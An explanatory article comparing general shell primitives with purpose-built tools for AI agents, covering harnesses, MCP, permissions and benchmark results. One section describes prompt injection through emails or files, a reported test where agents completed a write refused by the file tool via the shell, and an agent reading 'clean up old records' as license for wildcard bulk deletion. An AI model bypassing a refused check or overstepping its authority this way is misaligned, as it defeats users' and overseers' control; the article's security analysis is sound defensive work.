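# Tools and permissions for AI agents: general primitives or purpose-built tools

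## What are an agent's tools and permissions, and what is the choice between primitives and purpose-built tools?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. By itself, a language model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file, send an email or move money. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, offers it a list of operations, or tools, runs the ones it requests and returns the results as text. A permission is a rule, enforced by software, about which uses of the tools are allowed.

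Developers disagree about which tools to give an agent. Some provide a few general tools, or primitives, which aren't designed for any particular task and which the agent can combine freely. The best known is a command shell, a program that lets a user control a computer by typing instructions. Others write purpose-built tools, each for one task or service, with knowledge of that task built in. The choice affects both how well the agent works and what a permission can refer to, so it is hard to decide on tools and permissions separately.

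### The loop and the tool call

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the list of tools, standing instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

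For each tool, the model receives only a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. Codex's `shell` tool takes a command and, optionally, a working directory and a time limit. Bolin's example also includes a weather tool, which requires a latitude and a longitude and only reports the weather. To read a project's introductory file, the model outputs the name `shell` with the argument `cat README.md`, where `cat` is the command for printing a file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's text to the model's input, with the same identifier as the call so that the model can match the two.

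A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that it can handle in one query. It is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and tool descriptions, earlier calls and earlier results all count against it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of an address book. An ordinary program can easily check every contact in turn, but an agent whose tool returns the whole book has to read it token by token. A tool that searches for one name avoids this.

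Many tools come from outside services, which commonly offer them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The harness sends a server the request `tools/list` and receives the tools' records, then sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments and receives a result. According to the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a failed call should return an explanation the model can act on, such as that a departure date must be in the future. The same page recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, though the protocol does not require any particular way of involving a person.

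The main security problem also enters through tool results. A prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly treats as instructions. The user's request, the harness's rules and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model cannot tell them apart. Screening out every instruction in a result would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which is outside text that should change what the agent does. The paper distinguishes useful instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where text came from, so a harness has to allow for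 the possibility that any call it receives was prompted by a stranger's text.

### The comparison with system calls

Operating systems have used a similar arrangement for decades. An ordinary program cannot access the disk or the network directly. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The set of calls is small and changes slowly. It includes calls to open a file, read from it, write to it, and start a process. The original argument for primitives is that programs as different as web browsers and payroll software can use the same calls, without the kernel's developers having to foresee either.

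A second advantage of this arrangement is that the kernel can check every request, since all of them pass through it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) lists the properties that make this checking practical: the system call is the only legal route, each call has an exact form, a published standard specifies its effects, and an engineer can analyse a program's calls before running it.

Li and colleagues treat the tool call as the agent's system call, and MCP servers as device drivers, the add-ons that let a kernel handle new hardware. They then ask whether agents also have a kernel's checkpoint, using long-standing criteria from computer security. A trustworthy checkpoint must examine every access, be safe from tampering by whatever it governs, and be simple enough for someone to verify. They tested three command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and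 Google's Gemini CLI, and found that the checks on file paths were inside individual tools. When the file tool refused a write, the agent could complete the same write through the shell. The tests cover particular product versions running without a person present, and they show whether a boundary holds, not how often an attack succeeds. Still, a kernel that checked one route to the disk and ignored another would be considered broken. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in many personal assistants of the OpenClaw type, where the model, the tools and file access all operate inside one trust domain, with no kernel-like boundary between them.

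Better engineering could probably fix those faults. The deeper problem with the comparison is that an agent's next step, unlike a program's code, isn't fixed in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, and so can list the permissions it needs and show them to the user at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that with an agent "there is no fixed program to analyze", because the model in effect writes a new program for each request. Their example is a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and bug reports. On that site, the agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written that rule before the user made the request, and if the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the rule has to change. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) concludes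 that permission for an agent must depend on context, whereas a traditional kernel checks only the privileges a program already holds.

The other weak point is that the model learns what a tool does from a description in ordinary language, whereas a specification defines the effect of a `write` call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" as authority for bulk deletion and calls `delete_records` with a wildcard, a symbol that matches everything. The call is well formed, so a checkpoint that looked only at its form would pass it.

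### Few tools or general tools

The argument for primitives often runs together two separate matters: how many tools there are, and how much task knowledge each one holds.

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish them. Its test environments present the same underlying functions to the agent as eight to ten tools, as four, as two, or as one. In the smart-home version, the finest division has eight tools, including `set_device` and `read_sensor`. The coarsest has a single tool, `smart_home`, whose `action` argument names the operation. The agent still has to know which operation it needs, but it specifies it in an argument instead of by choosing a tool.

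With one entry, `smart_home` is as small as an interface can be, but it is not a primitive because it can do only what its programmers wrote for it. An agent could not use it to plot last week's temperatures or save them to a file unless someone had added that action. A shell is also one tool with one required argument, but that argument is a small program that can combine operations in ways nobody listed, whereas the `action` argument selects from a menu written in advance. Unix contains both kinds of interface. Besides `read` and `write`, it has a system call named `ioctl`, which takes a numeric request code and does something different depending on the code, such as ejecting a disc.

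| | Little task knowledge in each tool | Much task knowledge in each tool |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | `shell` | `smart_home` with an `action` argument |
| Many tools | separate tools to read a file, write a file, query a database, send a web request | `set_device`, `read_sensor` and six more |

Paschalides and colleagues call their finest division "primitive tools", meaning that each tool performs a single operation. But `set_device` is useless outside a smart home, so it is purpose-built in the sense used here. A purpose-built tool can also shorten the list of tools. Anthropic recommends replacing three tools, which fetch a customer's record, list the transactions and list the notes, with one named `get_customer_context` that does all three in a single call. Tools vary in how much task knowledge they contain. A database tool that accepts any query is built with knowledge of databases but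 not of customers, so it falls between the shell and `get_customer_context`, closer to the shell.

### Forty refunds

To illustrate the choice, suppose a shop's payment system charged 40 customers twice in March, and an employee asks an agent to refund the extra charges and write to each customer. Developers test agents on similar tasks. In one of Anthropic's sample tasks, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find out whether the same fault affected anyone else.

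**(a) A shell and a payment key.** The key is a secret string that the payment company accepts as proof that a request comes from the shop. The model's first command downloads the March charges into a file. Its second runs a short script that groups the charges by customer and amount and prints every group with two entries. Suppose this prints 43 groups. The model checks them, finds that three customers did place two identical orders, and removes those three groups. It then writes a script that sends a refund request for each of the remaining 40. The harness receives one tool call for all 40 refunds, with an argument like `python refund.py`. Another script sends the letters.

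**(b) General tools for database queries, web requests and email.** The model queries the shop's database for pairs of matching charges and removes the three false matches as before. For each of the 40 customers, it then sends the payment company a web request with the number of the charge to reverse, and emails the customer. The job takes at least 81 calls: one query, 40 web requests and 40 emails. The harness receives each call with its arguments, and can attach the payment key itself so that the model never handles the key. However, each refund reaches the harness as a request to a web address, so someone must have configured it to recognize that requests to this address move money.

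**(c) A tool named `refund_duplicate_charge`** takes only an order number. Its code looks up the order, confirms that it has two identical charges, reverses the later one, stops if a refund has already gone out, and emails a standard letter. The model still needs a list of orders to pass in, so the programmer must also supply a tool such as `list_duplicate_charges`. The job then takes 41 calls, and the model cannot refund the wrong amount because the tool has no argument for an amount.

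The designs differ in who decides what a duplicate is. In (a) and (b) the model decides during the run, as it writes its script or query, and it can correct itself when the three odd cases turn up. In (c) the programmer decided months earlier. If the programmer was careful, the three double orders never appear on the list. But if a customer has three charges and the code expects exactly two, the agent can only report the problem.

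### What the agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do

Designing an agent involves setting both its abilities and its permissions. Its abilities are everything its tools and access keys make possible, and its permissions are the subset of those that software allows.

In (a), the agent's ability goes far beyond its permission. Depending on how the payment company issues keys, the agent may be able to refund any charge from any month, in any amount, and a shell with network access could also send the customer list to a stranger, none of which the task requires. Security engineers call this excess ambient authority, meaning authority that a program holds because of who started it. They contrast it with the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the authority its current task needs. In (c), ability and permission nearly match because the programmer wrote the limits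 into the tool. The match isn't exact, since `refund_duplicate_charge` would also work on an order from April.

Some harnesses record a tool's description and its permissions together. In *Agentao* (2026), a harness that developers can embed in other software, each tool's entry holds a name, a schema and a description, which the model uses to understand what it can do with the tool. The entry also holds a read-only flag and a confirmation requirement, which the harness uses to decide what to allow. In read-only mode, the harness denies every tool that lacks the flag. This works well for `refund_duplicate_charge`, which is never read-only. It works badly for a shell, which can print a file with one command and delete it with another, so no single flag is right for both. The web-request tool in (b) has the same problem. The more general the tool, the less its name reveals about what a given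 call will do, and the more a permission has to depend on the call's arguments or effects.

An MCP server can instead list only the tools that the caller's credentials cover, so the model never sees the rest. The server can also attach notes about how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client therefore shouldn't permit a tool just because an untrusted server describes it as harmless.

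One agent often has both kinds of tool, and different parties then enforce the limits on each. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which is enforced outside the model and limits what a running program can reach, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails. If the shop's employee gave Codex a shell and also connected it to a payment server with a refund tool, Codex would sandbox the shell, but the refund tool's safety would depend on whoever wrote the server.

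## Can a shell and a few general tools do the work of many?

In the refund example, an agent with a shell could find the double charges even though no programmer had written a tool for finding them. One line would do it:

`grep 2026-03 charges.csv | cut -d, -f2,3 | sort | uniq -d`

The vertical bar, or pipe, sends the output of one command to the next. Here `grep` keeps the charges from March, `cut` keeps the columns with the customer and the amount, `sort` puts identical lines next to each other, and `uniq -d` prints one copy of every line that occurs more than once. All four programs are decades old, and none was written specifically for payments.

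### Commands that combine

With ten such commands, an agent can form 10 pipelines of one command, 100 of two, 1,000 of three and 10,000 of four, if commands can repeat. That makes 11,110 pipelines, before counting the different arguments each command accepts. *From “Everything is a File” to “Files Are All You Need”* traces the idea of combining simple commands to Unix in the 1970s, whose designers gave very different resources the same interface so that programs could work together.

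An agent with ten purpose-built tools can also call them in 11,110 different orders of up to four calls, so the number alone doesn't show that the shell is better. The shell's advantage is that it runs the whole sequence in a single call and passes data directly from one command to the next. With separate tools, the model has to read each result and copy the relevant parts into its next request. Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*, describes the move to MCP as losing the ability to "compose without inference", where inference means running the model. Developers have since narrowed this gap with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls purpose-built tools. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer it, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026).

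The 11,110 sequences include all the wrong ones too, so the count doesn't show that an agent will pick a right one. For example, if the model leaves `sort` out of the line above, the pipeline misses a customer's two charges when other lines separate them, because `uniq` compares only neighbouring lines. It also reports no error.

Agents often combine commands in practice. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, analysed records of Claude and Codex using bash, a common shell. Of Claude's 158,610 shell calls, 84.2% ran more than one program, and the average call ran 5.62. Codex combined programs in only 28.7% of its 264,670 calls and averaged 1.53 programs per call. These figures count programs run one after another as well as pipelines. Since Codex does well on the benchmarks below, combining many programs is probably a style of working rather than a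 requirement for success.

### Familiar languages and saved results

Models can write such lines because their training data contains vast amounts of shell and Python code. A shell therefore needs almost no description, unlike an unfamiliar purpose-built tool.

Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, compared the token use of MCP servers and shell scripts for web browsing. One popular MCP server for controlling a browser has 21 tools, whose descriptions take 13,700 tokens, and another has 26 tools and takes 18,000. He replaced them with four short scripts that the agent runs from the shell and a 225-token file explaining how to use them. The comparison somewhat favors the scripts, since the servers have to cover many people's needs and the scripts only his. The scripts are also purpose-built: one opens a page, another takes a screenshot. When he needed cookies that none of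 the scripts could read, he had the agent write another script. The agent still needed task knowledge, but the shell let him put it into small programs whose instructions the agent reads only when it needs them.

Models' familiarity with command-line programs from training is a stronger argument for `grep` than for a company's in-house program. Ronacher found that command-line programs often failed on first use because they differ between platforms and versions and sometimes lack documentation. Anthropic's models sometimes had trouble passing a line break or a control character to a command, and a program whose syntax was unknown and absent from the training data could become "quite a frustrating experience".

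A shell also reduces how much the model has to read. The agent in the refund example saves the March charges to a file and reads only the 43 suspicious groups. Zechner points out that the results of an MCP tool normally have to pass through the context window before the agent can save them or combine them with other data. This uses tokens and requires the model to accurately copy data that a program could have moved.

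The last argument for primitives is that developers don't have to rebuild a shell when models improve, because it contains no guess about what the model can't do alone. A purpose-built tool often reflects such a guess by its programmer, and a better model can make that guess obsolete.

### Vercel's data-query agent

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, from December 2025, describes how the company acted on this argument. Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, has an internal agent, d0, that answers employees' questions about company data by turning them into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The engineers expected the model to get lost among the tables, so they gave it tools such as `SearchSchema`, `JoinPathFinder` and `SyntaxValidator`, along with long instructions and pre-selected context. They had to adjust these aids for each new model.

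They then deleted most of this and let the model, Claude Opus 4.5, explore the files describing the data with `grep`, `cat` and `ls`. Vercel's write-up calls the result an agent with one tool, but the code it includes shows 17 tools reduced to two: one that runs commands and `ExecuteSQL`, which queries the database.

| Vercel's measurements, five queries | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
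| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The test had only five queries, and one of them accounts for the whole improvement in success. The old design failed that query after 724 seconds and 100 steps, while the new design solved it in 141 seconds and 19 steps. If the average time includes the failed run, that run makes up more than half of the old design's total time. Vercel's step counts are inconsistent. It reports an average of about 12 steps for the old design, but a single run of 100 steps would bring the average over five queries to at least 20.

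Vercel was also measuring its own product, and it sells the sandbox where the new agent runs its commands. It removed tools, instructions and pre-selected context together, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the effect came from removing the tools. Vercel says the result also depended on files that already had consistent names and clear definitions. It warns that a team with badly documented data that switched to raw file access would "just get faster bad queries".

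Vercel had made the broader claim, in *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, that agents that are good at handling files of code will be good at handling files of anything, such as support tickets or sales calls. Goyal (2026) tested this in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*. He gave agents questions about a collection of GitHub bug reports and proposed code changes, ranging from how many open reports mention security to which bugs someone later claimed to have fixed. One agent could query a database with SQL, another had bash and the same data as files, and a third had simple tools for searching and reading those files.

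In the first round, the SQL agent answered everything correctly, cost $0.51 and took 45 seconds. The bash agent scored 52.7%, below the 63.0% for the simple file tools, and it cost $3.34 and took 401 seconds. It scored this low despite writing unusually elaborate pipelines, which is direct evidence that skill at combining commands doesn't guarantee correct answers.

Flaws in the experiment caused some of the gap. The bash program was slow with 68,000 files, and five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. After Goyal and Vercel's engineers fixed both problems, the gap narrowed considerably, and the most reliable agent was the one with both bash and a database. It ran SQL queries and then checked the answers by searching the files, which used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone.

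These results are evidence against using only a shell, but little evidence against general tools. Free-form SQL queries are also fairly general, and Vercel kept a tool for them. For structured data with clear columns, a query language is a better general tool than text search.

### Schmid's agent with a shell and a media viewer

In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) went further and removed every tool from a coding agent except bash and a viewer for images and other media. A few months earlier he had recommended separate, robust tools for reading, searching and editing files. He changed his mind because newer models had become much better at writing small throwaway programs.

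In one of his simplified examples, an agent renames a value in a payment program from `amount` to `amount_cents` to make clear that the number is in cents. The change affects four files. The agent sends one shell call, which starts with a short Python script. For each file, the script lists the old pieces of text, their replacements and how often each old piece should occur. It reads all four files and counts the occurrences. If any count is off, for example because someone has edited the file in the meantime, the script stops before changing anything. Otherwise it makes the replacements in memory and then writes the four files. The same call then tidies the formatting, checks the code for errors, runs three sets of tests and prints a short summary of the changes.

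With an edit tool that replaces one piece of text at a time, the same change would take at least five edits, and the project would be in an inconsistent state between the first and the last. But the script checks only the places the model listed, so it would miss a fifth file that the model overlooked. In the version Schmid prints, later commands run even if an earlier one fails, and the shell reports only whether the last one succeeded. The last command just prints a summary, so the call can count as a success after a failed test, and the model has to notice the failure in the output.

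Schmid compared this setup with one that had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching, on the same coding tasks under the same conditions. He reports performance "on par or better", but doesn't give the scores, the number of tasks or the names of the models. His scripts show that such work can be done in one call, but not how often it succeeds.

His harness is less bare than the list of tools suggests, because he moved several protections out of the tools and into the software around the shell:

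- The harness cuts off very long output and explains how to request a smaller part, since one careless command could otherwise fill the context window.
- It reports whether a command succeeded, how long it took and whether it ran out of time.
- It controls access to files and the network, and screens destructive actions, outside the model. Doing this reliably for a shell is a difficult problem in its own right.
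- It lets the agent start a long-running command, check on it later and stop it.

Some of the engineering work has therefore moved from purpose-built tools to these protections. A developer who deletes the file-reading tool without adding any of them has the weaker kind of shell that Schmid originally advised against.

He also makes exceptions. The media viewer stayed because a shell returns text, so it can save a screenshot but cannot show it to the model. Browser control is another exception because a browser tool can click, wait for the page to settle and return a picture in one call, whereas the shell needs one step to produce the picture and another to view it. Some connections to outside services may similarly benefit from their own tools.

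Schmid justifies the design with the "Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. The parallel fits tools like Vercel's `JoinPathFinder`, which did part of the model's reasoning for it. But it supports SQL and Python as much as the shell, since they are just as general. It also has little bearing on a tool that exists to impose a limit, such as the refund tool without an argument for the amount, because the shop may still want the limit even when a more capable model needs less help.

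### Scores for agents that have only a shell

Two shell-only agents have published results on the same models as richer harnesses, which makes up for some of what Schmid leaves out.

The smaller one, mini-SWE-agent, is a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent, an agent with special commands for viewing and editing code. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms. According to its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it runs each command in a fresh process. If the model changes directory in one call, the next call still starts in the original directory, so the model has no session to keep track of.

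The other is Terminus, the reference agent of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as training a model or repairing a system. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains that products like Claude Code were poorly suited to measuring models, because some stop to ask for approval and their makers may have tuned them for their own models. Terminus has one tool, a terminal session that stays open. The model sends keystrokes to it, so it can scroll, move through a menu or use a text editor as a person would. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the current version, Terminus 2, in which each reply contains an analysis, a plan, the commands, and a field for whether the task is complete.

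Open sessions were one of Ronacher's main worries in 2025. When he had Claude control a debugger through tmux, the same session software Terminus uses, it sometimes renamed the session or lost track of it. He replaced tmux with another general tool, a Python interpreter that keeps its state between calls. With it, an agent found the bugs in a test program in about seven calls and 45 seconds, then saved its steps as a script that repeated the job in one call and under five seconds. Terminus removes some of the difficulty by having its harness maintain the session, so the model only has to type. With Terminus, Claude Opus 5.5 now completes 87.6% of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks and GPT-6 Astra completes 87.3%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

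Vals AI, an independent testing company, also ran mini-SWE-agent on 500 SWE-bench tasks. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, 97.0%. A bare shell is evidently enough for nearly all of these tasks. Showing whether a richer harness would do better requires comparing harnesses with the same model.

| Benchmark and tester | Model | Shell-only agent | Richer harness |
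|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminal-Bench | Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) |
| | GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex) |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI | GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 57.3% (Codex) |
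| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |

The two testers disagree about which kind of harness is ahead. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.4% in one test and 57.3% in the other on the same benchmark, and neither tester explains the difference. Vals AI's Codex runs took about half as long per task as its Terminus 2 runs, so the model may have been running with different settings. The 26-point gap between two tests of one product is far larger than most of the differences between products, so we can't reliably rank harnesses from this table.

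The richer harnesses did save money and time in Vals AI's SWE-bench runs, so a small interface doesn't always make an agent cheaper. Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 per task and took over nine minutes in mini-SWE-agent, compared with $0.67 and just over two minutes in Claude Code.

Some older or smaller models lost far more in the bare terminal. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.4 mini at 66.1% in Codex and 36.9% in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 at 77.3% and 54.8%. GPT-6 Astra scores 87.4% in Codex according to Snorkel AI, almost the same as Vals AI's figure for it in Terminus 2. This fits the idea that better models need less help from the harness, but it is weak evidence because the two scores come from different testers. These benchmarks may also now be too easy to reveal a difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 81.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2, but 19.1% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0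 in mini-SWE-agent, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

Even a reliable gap between harnesses would not measure the value of purpose-built tools. Codex works mainly through a shell, so comparing it with Terminus 2 largely compares two shell agents. The rest of a harness can also make a large difference. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model and tools the same and changed only how the harness shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent got stuck. With a very small context window, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

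### Experiments that change the tools

A fairer test keeps the harness and changes only the tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, 2026) did this with Claude Code and Codex, comparing their normal tools with bash alone and with a single tool for running code. Within each combination of agent and task type, the pass rates were statistically tied. Costs differed, and the cheapest option depended on both the agent and the task type.

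Restricting an agent to bash can still change how it works. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a full set of tools with bash alone on four models. With bash alone, all four returned less often to files they had already edited. The models also created or replaced whole files more often instead of changing a few lines. For the smallest model, repeat edits fell from an average of 3.3 per task to 0.4, and the share of whole-file writes rose from 28% to 64%. The purpose-built tools made each action simpler, but the models often needed more actions and more rounds of repair. Replacing a whole file also has a drawback, because the model must correctly reproduce every line it doesn't mean to change.

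Coding suits the shell, so office work is a better test. *Is Bash All You Need?* tested agents on two collections of workplace tasks, one of them set in a simulated software company. Agents with only bash outscored agents that called purpose-built tools, whether one at a time or from code. Bash was also among the cheapest options. Adding purpose-built tools to bash did not detectably improve the combined scores.

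*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reached a similar result on several business platforms. Agents that wrote code in a terminal and sent requests directly to a platform matched or outperformed agents with MCP tools and agents that clicked through web pages. But each task needed only a few requests to one platform, and the paper leaves long jobs across several platforms for future work. The approach also requires a platform that accepts such requests, and a browser was still useful where the web page offered a more direct route.

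## When do purpose-built tools do better?

A purpose-built tool helps when its code does something that the model would otherwise do badly, slowly or not at all. The refund tool from the earlier example, `refund_duplicate_charge`, replaces several steps with one call. Its reply can be one line with the amount and date, whereas the payment company's own record of a refund might have fifty fields. If an order has only one charge, the tool can reject the call with an explanation that there is nothing to refund, which is more useful to the model than an error number. Its code also contains the shop's rule of reversing the later of two charges, which the model could not have learned in training.

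How much these benefits matter depends heavily on the model. The best-known experimental evidence for purpose-built tools dates from 2024, and much of the advantage has since disappeared with stronger models.

### SWE-agent

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that human programmers rarely work in a bare shell. They use editors that number lines, search across files and mark mistakes as the programmer types. Models at the time couldn't operate programs with windows and menus, so the Princeton team built a text version of these features. They called it an agent-computer interface, meaning the commands an agent can give and the form in which the results come back.

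SWE-agent ran on top of a Linux shell, and the model could still use ordinary commands. The team added four things:

- A file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time and states how many lines lie above and below them. The model can scroll or jump to a line.
- An editor replaces a range of lines, such as 404 to 407, with new text and then displays the changed passage. A syntax checker examines each edit first. If the edit introduces a serious error, the editor discards it and shows the model the error, with the code before and after.
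- Search commands return a short summary of the matches. If there are more than 50, they return none and suggest a more specific query.
- The harness keeps the last five results in full and shortens each older one to a single line.

In a plain shell, GPT-4 Turbo changed files mainly by rewriting the whole file or by using `sed`, a program that replaces text by pattern and is awkward for changes that span several lines. Neither method displays the result, so the model could easily miss a bad edit.

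On 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with only a shell when both prompts included an example of a solved task. Without the example, the scores were 16.3% and 7.3%. SWE-agent's advantage was therefore 7 points with the example and 9 points without it. The introduction to the SWE-agent paper gives the advantage as 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

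Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, a method known as ablation, to find out which ones mattered.

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editor, only shell commands for editing | 10.3% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
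| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |

The editor mattered most. Without it, the agent did no better than one with a bare shell, even though it still had the viewer and search commands. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, since 2.3 points is only seven of the 300 tasks.

The model did worse with the one-at-a-time search than with no search commands at all. The team had based the search on text editors made for people, where a person presses "next" until something looks right. The model tended to press "next" until it had seen every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

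The syntax check helped because failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one edit that the checker rejected. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

### What later models did to this advantage

The team had refined these tools by watching where GPT-4 Turbo went wrong, so the design partly reflected that model's weaknesses. About a year later, the developers concluded that more capable models had made much of it unnecessary, writing on the project page of mini-swe-agent, the shell-only successor, that "a lot of this is not needed at all to build a useful agent". They recommend mini-swe-agent as the default and suggest the original mainly to people who want to experiment with tools. Mini-swe-agent scored over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark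 uses a different selection of tasks from the 300 above, but the selection is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 18%.

Weaker models still benefit from purpose-built tools, as the scores in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* show. Its full set consisted of eight tools, namely bash, six for working with files and one for fetching web pages. The number after each model's name in the table is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

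| Model | SWE-bench Verified, eight tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, eight tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the smallest model lost more than half its score without the extra tools, while the largest did slightly better without them. Removing the tools also cut the largest model's cost per task by about half on SWE-bench and 30% on Terminal-Bench. The two strongest models' gains from using bash alone on Terminal-Bench were small enough that they could be due to chance.

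Mistral's results show that general ability isn't the whole explanation. With all eight tools, it had the best SWE-bench score of the four, but its score fell 23 points with bash alone. About a third of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench ended without changing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the other tools.

The smallest model did worse with only bash partly because its training habits didn't suit the unfamiliar interface. It kept calling tools that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. The eight-tool version also included protections that bash lacked, such as an automatic check after each edit, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of these protections.

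The editor has lasted best of SWE-agent's additions, which fits the ablation. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes current best practice for coding agents as a shell plus an editor that replaces exact pieces of text. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives most models just a shell and an editor. Schmid's agent is an exception because it dropped even the editor.

### Anthropic's advice on writing tools

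Many purpose-built tools are for work other than coding, and connect an agent to calendars, chat systems and customer records. Anthropic developed its advice on tools largely by improving ones like these for its own staff and testing them with Claude. It warns against the common shortcut of turning every operation that a service offers programmers into a tool.

In Anthropic's calendar example, an agent with the tools `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` has to book a meeting with Jane. It would have to find her in the list of users, read her calendar and the user's, compare the gaps, and create the event. Every appointment in both calendars takes up space in the context window, and the model could misread any of them. Anthropic suggests a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. It prefers a `search_logs` tool to a `read_logs` tool for the same reason as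 in the address-book example.

The advice also covers what a tool sends back. In an example from Slack, a workplace chat service, a detailed reply takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. The concise reply contains only the text of the conversation, while the detailed one adds the identifiers the agent needs for further calls, such as fetching the replies to a message. Neither is always better, so Anthropic gives the tool an argument that lets the model choose.

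Many services identify each record by a long random string of letters and digits, which takes up space and is easy for a model to get wrong. Anthropic reports, without giving a figure, that replacing these strings with readable names or with 0, 1, 2 and so on significantly improved Claude's precision when looking things up.

Anthropic and the MCP specification both recommend error messages that explain how to correct a call. A tool's description also affects how a model uses it. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results until Anthropic improved the tool's description.

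Anthropic checked its improvements on tasks it had not used while making them, so the gains weren't limited to the practice tasks. These tests compared versions of the same tools, for Slack and for Asana, a project-management service. They are evidence that well-designed tools beat badly designed ones, but they don't show whether either would beat a shell.

Anthropic's advice and Schmid's both lead to a short list of tools, but Schmid removes task knowledge from the tools while Anthropic adds more. `schedule_event` replaces three tools and contains more task knowledge than any of them, so it is further from a primitive. It is also less flexible. If Jane has no free hour, an agent with the three smaller tools can see that one of her appointments is an optional lunch and suggest that slot, but an agent with only `schedule_event` can do this only if the programmer anticipated the case.

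### TheMCPCompany

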